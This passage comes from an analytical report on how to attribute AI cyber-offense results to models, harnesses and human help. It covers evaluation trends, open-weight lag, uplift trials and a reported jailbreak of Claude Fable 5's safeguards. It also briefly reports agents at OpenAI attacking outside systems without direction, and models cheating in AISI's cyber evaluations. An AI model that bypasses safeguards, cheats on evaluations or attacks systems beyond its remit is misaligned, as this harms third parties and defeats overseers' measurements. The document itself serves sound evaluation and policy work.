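The other targets required human work at different points. In Windows drivers, most of the agents' suspicions were false, and a person had to sort through those that automatic checks did not eliminate. With firmware, an agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, recommended brands and models, and needed someone to operate the devices. On about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities and had run a demonstration of each. A second group of agents cut the list in half, but people still found many false positives among the rest, such as attacks that worked only in the test environment.

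The amount of human help also depends on the target. Bajaj and colleagues contrast their Linux exploit with a report of a model "autonomously exploiting FreeBSD". FreeBSD lacks two common defences against memory attacks by default, and their own exploit had to defeat one of them. Anthropic, discussing what appears to be the same FreeBSD exploit, says that it required human guidance. Without a record of that guidance, readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

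In Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, people chose the operating system and validated the reports, while the model decided which files to search first. "Autonomous" in this search included working out where in the code to look, which the DARPA organisers had partly done for their finalists.

Lbath and colleagues assign A5 to only a few cases, including a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside companies' systems without human direction. No one had picked the targets or even intended the search.

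### Missing denominators

Published discoveries are a selected sample. A search that finds nothing rarely leads to a paper, and a team that fails on ten targets and succeeds on one will usually write about the success.

The DARPA final, whose full list of targets is public, shows how much such a list can matter. The systems found 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects. The scored challenges came from 24 repositories, so even with seven systems searching, only 10 of 24 (42%) had a real find. Without the list, a reader might assume that the systems found something new wherever they looked.

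Most published results omit the number of projects searched. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities across 26 projects, but that count of projects includes only those where it found something. Its success rate per project would be 100% if the team searched only those 26, but 10% if it searched 260. In the second case, a maintainer deciding whether to run the system should be much less confident that it will find anything.

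The number of genuine reports also needs to be compared with the number submitted. Lbath and colleagues give figures for XBOW, an agent that submitted 1,060 reports to companies through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. The companies had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those genuine, or about 638. Depending on the outcome of the 174 open reports, between 60% and 77% of all submissions could be genuine. Companies had fixed only 130 by then, or 12% of all submissions. These percentages exclude suspected vulnerabilities that the agent or its operators discarded before submitting anything.

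Even a careful organiser can get the denominator wrong. DARPA first announced that the finalists had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities, or 77%. A review later reduced the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86%. DARPA also writes that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but that figure is 43 out of all 63 planted vulnerabilities. As a share of the 54 that the teams identified, 43 is 80%.

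### A short disclosure table

Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. Seven entries would cover most of what a reader needs to compare two discoveries:

| Entry | Team Atlanta in the DARPA final | Arizona State's Linux search | Anthropic's OpenBSD search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Several, mainly o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
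| Harness | Code published | Outlined | Described |
| Targets tried | All listed | Kernel named, areas searched not listed | OpenBSD, one starting file per agent |
| Runs | One, of about 143 hours | Not given | About 1,000 |
| Total cost | $103,300, without preparation | Not given | Under $20,000, without validation |
| Interventions | None allowed | Described for one bug | Initial request described, no full log |
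| Reports rejected | 118 of 1,003 crash inputs passed | Not given | Not given for this search |

Only the competition entry comes close to filling every row, largely because the organisers fixed the rules and required logs. The last row also needs a note on when the rejections happened. Team Atlanta's official accuracy was 91%, although only 12% of its logged crash inputs passed verification. The figures are compatible because the system tested inputs and removed duplicates before submitting them. Some logs were cut short, so the 1,003 figure may be too low.

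Anthropic has published more about rejections elsewhere. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Mythos Preview. That figure measures the quality of the assessed reports, but it doesn't belong in the OpenBSD column because the findings come from many searches.

### Replaying a run without the help

A useful log of human steering would record the time of each intervention, its exact wording or action, what the person had already seen, and how long they spent on it. It should also include decisions to restart, extend or abandon a run. An entry such as "some human guidance" is of little use. The DARPA organisers required teams to log model requests and responses, but Zhang and colleagues still couldn't establish why some systems had failed. They recommend saving intermediate results, the agents' decisions and snapshots of the computing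 environment as well.

Snapshots would make it possible to test an intervention by experiment:

1. Save the agent's files, conversation and test machine just before a person steps in.
2. Start several copies from that point and give them the help.
3. Start the same number without it, with the same remaining budget.
4. Compare how often each group succeeds.

Some of the copies without help should still get a neutral message such as "keep trying", because any message may restart an agent that has given up. Otherwise the measured effect of the expert's idea would include the effect of extending the run.

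Suppose researchers replayed the Linux exploit from the end of the second day, and 6 of 10 copies succeeded with the expert's suggestion and none of 10 without it. If the suggestion made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 1% of the time. The agent might still be able to succeed without the suggestion, since an agent with a one-in-four chance of success would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

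Comparing past runs that received help with runs that didn't would be much less reliable than replaying from the same snapshot. People tend to step in when an agent is stuck, so the assisted runs are often the harder ones, and help could appear to make results worse. Replaying removes this problem.

Bajaj and colleagues told an agent to examine a closed-source Apple driver through a decompiler, but the decompiler wasn't running. The agent used a basic disassembler instead and still found problems. A single run can't show how much the decompiler normally helps, but it shows that the agent could make some progress without it.

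A replay is impossible if the company that runs the model has withdrawn the version used. Two interventions may also work only in combination, so researchers would need to remove them together as well as separately. Replays can't test the effect of the choice of target, because that choice comes before any snapshot. To test it, a team could draw targets at random from a list published beforehand and report the result for every one, including those where it found nothing.

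## What attribution does to forecasts of cyber capability

A disclosure table describes a single discovery, but a forecaster needs results from several dates, and the model is rarely the only thing that changed between them. Engineers also improve harnesses, and evaluators raise budgets and build harder targets. Any of these changes can affect how fast progress appears to be.

### Three trend lines

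Suppose a team scores its bug-finding on a fixed set of tasks. Last year it ran the best model of the day in a simple harness. Since then it has built a much better harness and bought access to a newer model. These scores are invented, in percent:

| | Simple harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20 | 35 |
| This year's model | 40 | 60 |

A forecaster can draw three trend lines from this table:

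| Trend line | Rise in a year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| New models in one unchanged harness | 20 to 40 | How much do newer models help someone who changes nothing else? |
| Best available system at each date | 20 to 60 | What could the best-equipped team do at each date? |
| Older models in today's harness | 35 to 60 | How much does a team with today's harness gain from the newer model? |

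The score rises 40 points between last year's model in the simple harness and this year's full system. Crediting the whole rise to the models would overstate their progress, because the newer model adds only 20 points in the simple harness and 25 in the current one. Using the outdated simple harness throughout understates progress, because the newer model scores 40 there but 60 in the harness the team already has, and the yearly gain is 20 points instead of 25.

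Running older models in today's harness can exaggerate model progress if engineers tuned that harness to the newest model, as Cloudflare did with Mythos Preview. The older model might have scored more than 35 in an equally good harness built for it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots the first two lines for SWE-bench, the coding benchmark. One line follows the strongest model in a minimal harness, and the other follows the strongest agent, which uses the best harness outside developers had built by each date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest models in the minimal harness did not match the previous generation's best agent. A forecaster who compared an older agent with a newer model in the minimal harness could therefore have concluded that AI was getting worse.

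Companies often release a new model and a new harness together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the model and an update to the Codex harness, and reports that together they complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup. That figure belongs in a forecast of the best available system, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without the harness update.

### Extrapolating a 40-point rise

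In the invented table, the full harness adds 15 points to last year's model and 20 points to this year's. So 15 to 20 points of the 40-point rise came from a harness the team built once. If the team expects the harness to improve as much again, the straight-line forecast for next year is a score of 100. If it expects only the model to improve, the forecast is 80 to 85.

Linear extrapolation works badly for scores near 100%, so forecasters may prefer to extrapolate the odds of success. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 60% means odds of 3 to 2, which is six times higher. Another sixfold rise would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The newer model alone multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in the simple harness and 2.8 in the full one. Applying only that gain to the 60% score gives a forecast of about 80%.

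| Assumption about next year | Straight line | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The harness gain repeats | 100% | 90% |
| Only the model gain repeats | 80–85% | 80–81% |

In forecasts of the length of task an AI system can complete, the difference made by attribution grows with the forecast period. Suppose that length rose eightfold in a year, or three doublings, one of which came from a new harness. Counting all three gives a doubling time of four months, while counting only the two from the models gives six. Over the next two years, task length would grow 64-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

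To justify treating the harness gain as repeatable, a forecaster would want a record showing that each new harness beat the previous one with the same model, at equal cost and on unseen tasks. It would also help to have a method for producing further gains, such as an automated search that engineers can rerun for every new model.

A gain from removing one particular obstacle is much less likely to recur. The general agents that Lee and colleagues tested could not validate anything until they had a way to run test programs, and they can gain that access for the first time only once. Repairing a faulty connection between a harness and a model is similar. Many improvements combine both kinds of gain, so a forecast should show both extrapolations and explain how much weight each gets.

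### AISI's trend and its token limit

The best-known cyber trend comes close to tracking new models in an unchanged harness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks, measured in human expert time, that models complete with an 80% success rate. Every model gets a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or nearly tripled each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a nearly sixfold rise each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from the periods they cover. The later one starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, whereas the earlier one appears to use data going back to 2023.

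The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so the test can't show how much longer the tasks could have been before the model failed.

AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that both the limit and the simple harness lower the scores. The limit now lowers scores more than it used to. Until late 2025, AISI found that extra tokens rarely helped, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models can keep making progress, so the limit may stop them partway through a task.

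By July 2026, AISI had estimated that the trend for the past year's leading models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. This is an illustration, because the 60% figure comes from a more recent group of models than the 4.7-month estimate. The low-budget trend is good evidence that the models themselves improved, since so little else changed, but the high-budget trend is a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

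Model updates and cheating can also affect a trend. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and it became the first model to complete the simulated attack Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster who recorded only the model's name would have missed the change. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check that a rising score doesn't come from models getting better at cheating.

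### Zero Energy and the conditions of a test

Once models solve the longest tasks available, evaluators have to build harder ones, and the new results can't be placed on the old trend line. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing attacks, with stronger security than its earlier ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a route deliberately planted for the attacker. Zero Energy has no such route, and it tests a whole attack on a network, so finding a vulnerability is only part of the task.

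AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models therefore cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, and the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. The widely quoted figures of five hours and $50 describe only the newer model's fastest run.

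Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval for the success rate of about 74% to 100%. That interval applies only to further runs under the same conditions, several of which differ from an attack on a real company:

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Raises it, compared with public use |
| Automated controls ran, but no security team responded | Raises it |
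| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login credentials | Raises it |
| The models had no internet access | Probably lowers it |
| The network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since it offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate |

If all three models had the same extra access, the setup error alone can't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. But the successes may have required that access. If all three models would have failed from outside the network, the newer models' advantage depends on already having a foothold inside it. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version, which would show how much of the result came from the extra access. AISI also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

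Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models, finding that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings could be correct, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

Irregular's shorter exercises also show why the absence of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Zero Energy tested vulnerability research and exploitation but had no security team, so it largely left out evasion, where the newer model had apparently not improved.

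AISI describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. That description is reasonable for what the models can do in this environment, but their success rate against a company with active defenders could be much lower. The result also doesn't provide a doubling time, because AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The result is still strong evidence of rapid progress, because AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

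### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so forecasters want to know how soon such models will match today's restricted ones. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the group's index of cyber ability, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

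In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The choice of test therefore changed the model's measured lag by about three months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

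A short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. If the length of the tasks they can handle doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as models six and a half months behind them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

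A better harness can change the lag in either direction. If scores rise at a steady rate,

lag = (C − O) / r

Here C is the best closed model's score, O is the best open-weight model's score, and r is the number of points the closed models gain per month. With a gap of 18 points and a rate of 3 points per month, the lag is six months. Now suppose everyone adopts a new harness that adds the same amount to every closed model, past and present:

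| Points added to closed models | Points added to the open-weight model | New lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 | 3 months |
| 12 | 3 | 9 months |

When open-weight and closed models both use the new harness, the lag between them changes only if the harness helps one group more than the other. The lag can also be measured as the time since a closed system first achieved what an open-weight system can do now. Earlier closed systems were scored without the new harness, so their scores stay the same. If the harness adds 12 points to the open-weight model, this second lag falls from six months to two.

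Some of the evidence suggests that better harnesses will shorten the lag. The detailed prompt that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested cut GLM-5.1's deficit relative to GPT-5.5 by about 70%. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and says this probably made it underestimate them slightly. On tasks that both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so the same money buys about two and a half times as many attempts with the open-weight model.

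Longer tasks may have the opposite effect. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 initially kept pace with Opus 4.6 but stalled after 11 of the 32 steps. A harness that lets agents work for days would help the closed model more if the open-weight one can't use the extra time. AISI couldn't tell whether the stall came from a lack of cyber skill or from difficulty with long-term planning. A harness that stores plans and progress might fix a planning problem, but it would do much less about a lack of skill.

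Defenders also need to know what an open-weight model can already do, which they can't learn from a lag in months. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. They showed roughly where each bug was, so the model did not have to search the whole browser and could succeed despite being six months behind.

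### Whether harness gains will shrink

If better models need less help, forecasters should expect smaller gains from future harnesses. Micjm's analysis of generic harnesses is weak evidence for this. AISI's two SWE-bench lines also showed signs of converging by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether this was because harnesses were becoming less useful, because scores were approaching the benchmark's ceiling, or because developers had not yet built harnesses suited to the newest models.

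A harness can look less useful on newer models, even if it works equally well, when their scores are already close to 100%. Suppose a harness halves the number of failures. An older model that scores 40% without it would reach 70%, a gain of 30 points, while a newer model that scores 90% would reach 95%, a gain of only 5 points. Measuring the reduction in failures, or using harder tasks, would avoid this problem.

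Evidence also suggests that harnesses still help the strongest models. For example, MetaVul's improved instructions helped Claude Opus 5 more than they helped the older Opus 4.6. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, in the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". The standard run already used the maximum reasoning effort, so low effort doesn't explain the lower score. Solving puzzles is very different from finding vulnerabilities, but a 37-point difference makes it hard to argue that harnesses no longer matter for the best models.

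The evidence therefore doesn't support a forecast in which harness gains fall steadily to zero. Harness features that help a model recognise flaws may become less useful, while tools for running programs and managing long searches remain valuable. Forecasters should use a range of assumptions about future harness gains until someone repeats the same harness comparison across several generations of models.

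### When models build their own harnesses

Newer models can also do some of the work that engineers used to build into a harness. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an account by early users, describes the model directing and evaluating other agents, including agents that run on different models. Cloudflare's engineers had to write a scheduling program to do some of that work.

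The line for an unchanged harness is harder to interpret because a strong model can add tools during the run, even if the test starts every model with the same few. Its score then includes the benefit of a harness it built itself, using tokens from its own budget. The gap between a minimal harness and the best available one may shrink because models are building the missing parts, even if those parts matter as much as ever.

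It also gives forecasters a reason to treat some harness gains as repeatable. If each new model can build better tools than the last, harness improvements will continue without a human team having to start again each time. In the earlier example, the forecast would then be closer to 90% than to 80%. But a harness a model builds for one network may not help on another, so the gains would still need testing on unfamiliar targets.

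AISI could measure part of this effect by saving the tools that GPT-6.2 Astra built in Zero Energy and giving them to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would first have to remove any passwords, network maps or notes that reveal the solution. If GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded, its earlier failures were partly due to missing tools. If it still failed, the newer model's advantage would probably lie more in deciding what to do with the tools. Running the same test with GLM-5.3 would show whether tools built by a closed model can shorten the open-weight lag.

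## Judging how much a model adds to what people could already do

A decision to restrict a model depends on what people could do without it as well as on what it can do. Uplift is the difference a model makes to a particular person or group, compared with the tools they already have:

uplift(actor, model) = result(existing tools + model) − result(existing tools)

The model's contribution, as defined earlier, is measured with the harness, budget and people held fixed. Uplift includes the effects of any changes the actor would realistically make, such as an expert team rebuilding its harness around a new model or a novice attempting an attack they would otherwise never have tried.

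Suppose a new model finds a flaw in a mail server. These invented figures give three chances of finding the same flaw within a week:

| Actor | Existing tools | Without the new model | With it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Web browser and free scanner | 1% | 40% | 39 points |
| Expert team | Good harness with an older model | 85% | 95% | 10 points |
| Novice | Public coding agent with an equally good model | 40% | 40% | 0 |

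The novice gains 39 points or nothing, depending on what they had before. A larger uplift isn't always more dangerous. The expert team gains only 10 points, but it may know how to use the flaw against hundreds of companies.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows what happens without an agreed baseline. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as dangerous.

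Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating an exploit.

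The bypass clearly added something compared with Fable 5 with its safeguards working, but Anthropic used other public models as the baseline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as few, minor and previously known, and says those models could find them without any bypass. The company later reported that three other models, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, were able to find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

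If those tests were fair, the reported findings added almost nothing for anyone who could already use one of the other models. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had, or whether the models were given the whole codebase or only the vulnerable part. Supplying only the vulnerable part can make a flaw far easier to find, as it did in the FreeBSD tests. The findings are also only a sample of what the bypass might have produced, so reproducing a few known flaws isn't enough to support Anthropic's broader claim that the technique exposed only routine defensive work.

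The government's own baseline is harder to establish, because its letter gave no details of the national-security concern. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as continued wariness about making the technology broadly available, even with safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first, but only for known users, makes sense if the government was concerned about who would gain from the model.

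The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. None of this shows that officials accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models, since the safeguards had also changed.

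### A severity scale with a moving baseline

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

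- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, assessors stop and rate the finding 0, however easy the technique is to learn or use. According to Riegler and colleagues, a finding gets a zero if people could get a comparable result reasonably quickly from a public tool, provided that the tool runs in an "equivalent harness" and needs no additional expert input. For findings above zero, assessors can raise the total but not lower it.

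The baseline rises as public tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. The same output would receive a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

An invented case shows how much depends on the details. A researcher gets around a restricted model's safeguards and finds a memory error in a mail server. Evaluators then compare that model with a public one in two harnesses:

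| Harness | Restricted model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| File-by-file search, with AddressSanitizer confirming crashes | 4 of 10 runs, at $20 each | 2 of 40 runs, at $4 each |
| Ordinary coding agent with a short request | 3 of 10 runs | 0 of 40 runs |

In the file-by-file harness, each success costs $50 with the restricted model and $80 with the public one. The public model needs an average of 20 runs per success, but these could run in parallel within a day, and AddressSanitizer checks the results. The jailbreak therefore seems to deserve a score of zero for what it adds to what people could already do.

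Without AddressSanitizer, an expert would have to read about 20 reports per success instead of two or three. That extra reading is additional expert input, so the figure of zero no longer holds. The figure is also based on just two successes by the public model. The 95% interval for that model's success rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which puts its cost per success anywhere from $24 to about $660.

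The result is the opposite when both models use the ordinary coding agent, even though their harnesses are again equivalent. A novice who can only use that agent gains a great deal from the jailbreak. If the file-by-file harness is free and easy to run, the novice can use it with the public model, and the estimate of zero uplift still holds. If it took a specialist team months to build, that estimate applies only to people who have something like it. "Equivalent harness" is therefore too vague, and assessors should name a harness that the attacker they are worried about could obtain.

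Anthropic has an interest in the rule, since the Amazon findings, as the company describes them, would probably have scored zero under it. The principle is still sound, because restricting one model does little good if a freely available one gives the same people the same result. But the assessors should be independent of the developer, because whoever runs the comparison also decides how hard to try with the public model.

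### Who should assess the harness

A developer can test its model before release, but not with every harness that others will build later. Riegler and colleagues therefore argue that whoever assembles a harness should share the duty to assess what the harness and model can do together. Their example is the pipeline that found nine planted bugs with almost no help from its model.

They start from the principle, already present in European law, that responsibility follows control. Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, takes on a provider's duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of its whole product, including open-source parts that others wrote.

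The AI Act's roles are provider, deployer, distributor and importer, and a harness builder fits none of them neatly. Riegler and colleagues give three reasons:

- A provider's duties begin when it places a system on the market or puts it into service, and a harness built for internal testing may never reach that point.
- The rule on substantial modification assumes that a high-risk system already exists, but the starting point here is often a general-purpose model.
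- Commission guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A harness uses none.

They acknowledge that a regulator might stretch the rules to cover harness builders, and they don't propose a new form of liability. The duty they propose would apply to evaluators, integrators, red teams and procurement testers who report or rely on capability figures. They see it as an addition to access restrictions, because attackers would ignore it.

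Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. It has these powers even though no one has settled how to separate a model's capability from that of its harness.

The argument also depends on a developer's test being only a lower bound on what the model can do, because another team with a better harness or a larger budget may get more out of it. In SWE-Test, for instance, a developer who ran GLM-5.2 only in the weaker harness would have understated its performance fourfold. A score inflated by leaked answers or cheating is not a lower bound. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish the conditions of their tests, and to test especially thoroughly before releasing open weights, because developers cannot recall the weights once they are released.

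They admit that this is also the best argument for restricting access. If a developer can't tell how much others will get out of a model, limiting who has it is a reasonable precaution. They accept that restrictions delay wider access, but think other models will soon reach the same general level of capability. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

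That comparison doesn't show how long a restriction works against attackers, because GPT-5.5 is a closed model with its own safeguards. The lag of open-weight models, four to seven months by AISI's estimate, is a better guide. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI also warns that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass. A few months could be valuable if defenders use that time to find and fix bugs, but each new model would have to be restricted too to keep the advantage.

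Another objection is that most attackers lack the expertise to build a good harness, so keeping the best models from them still helps. Riegler and colleagues reply that state-backed groups and organised criminals have that expertise, and that publishing a harness makes it available to everyone else. The objection remains strong for the typical novice, at least until someone publishes a harness that is easy to use.

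Harnesses outlast models, which complicates the proposed duty. Someone who publishes a harness in May can test it with the models available then, but people will run it with stronger models in December. Because harness and model interact, the May results may be a poor guide to how the harness performs with those later models. The duty would work better if it also applied to anyone who pairs an existing harness with a new model and reports the result.

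### Trials of people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare their results. Few such trials exist in security, and the closest ones use prepared challenges instead of unknown bugs in real software.

The largest is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

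Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. The effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no uplift for novices to an uplift of nearly 40 points.

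Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. An open-weight model without working safeguards might have helped them more.

The results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process hung. Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours.

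This result can't be credited to newer models alone. The original participants used chatbots, so the follow-up changed the harness as well as the model. It also replaced the novice with a researcher typing simple prompts. Running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges would show how much of the change came from the harness. In at least one case, an agent built on progress a different model had left on the target system, so the time and cost figures may be slightly too low. Even so, by April 2026, someone who could install Claude Code could probably do things that trained participants had failed to do months earlier.

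### Understanding a program and finding its flaws

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied reverse engineering, the work of understanding a compiled program without its source code. The 24 novices and 24 experts in the study each analysed two small programs in a random arrangement, one with AI help and one without. The AI models, from the GPT-4o generation, could summarise functions, rename variables and point out possible vulnerabilities.

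The researchers graded each write-up and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices scored 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded scores. Experts' scores did not change significantly. With AI, novices' scores did not differ significantly from experts', but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

The grading scheme also tests understanding of a program more than finding its flaws. Of its 14 checkpoints, only about four concern a weakness, while five reward naming a standard algorithm, which language models do well. EURECOM (2025), a French research institute whose staff took part in the study, reports that participants trusted the vulnerability feature least and that its use was associated with poorer understanding. This may partly be because people turned to the feature when they were already stuck. In about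 20% of sessions, people pursued false leads from the AI, such as buffer overflows that did not exist.

These results are also dated. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. They tested whether they could show that each model scored at most one point out of seven below the best human participants. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 passed on both programs. Passing this test is better evidence of parity than finding no significant difference. A novice with one of these agents may no longer need to understand the program at all, so a trial of chat assistance measures only part of the uplift now available.

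A model can perform worse with a person directing it than on its own. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. Poor prompts and missing context were often the main obstacle. The best of 12 autonomous configurations would have finished second, at a cost of $96.32. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much AI helped participants, but it suggests that the same models can produce very different results when an agent, rather than a person, writes the prompts.

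Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 AI-assisted teams completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams in a larger contest on the Hack The Box platform. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained most in the same contest, the reverse of the pattern in the trials. The contest can't show how much of the difference came from AI, because teams entered in one category or the other and the AI-assisted ones may have differed in skill or motivation from the start.

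A trial designed to inform decisions about restricting a model would compare it with the best public model in the same harness, because "no AI" is no longer a realistic baseline for most people. It would also need to be larger, since detecting a rise in completion from 30% to 48% with 80% probability takes about 115 people per group, and novices and experts would each need their own groups. Trials of defenders matter too, because defenders may gain from the same model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial on fixing vulnerabilities in which each participant works both with and without AI.

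### What a discovery shows without a trial

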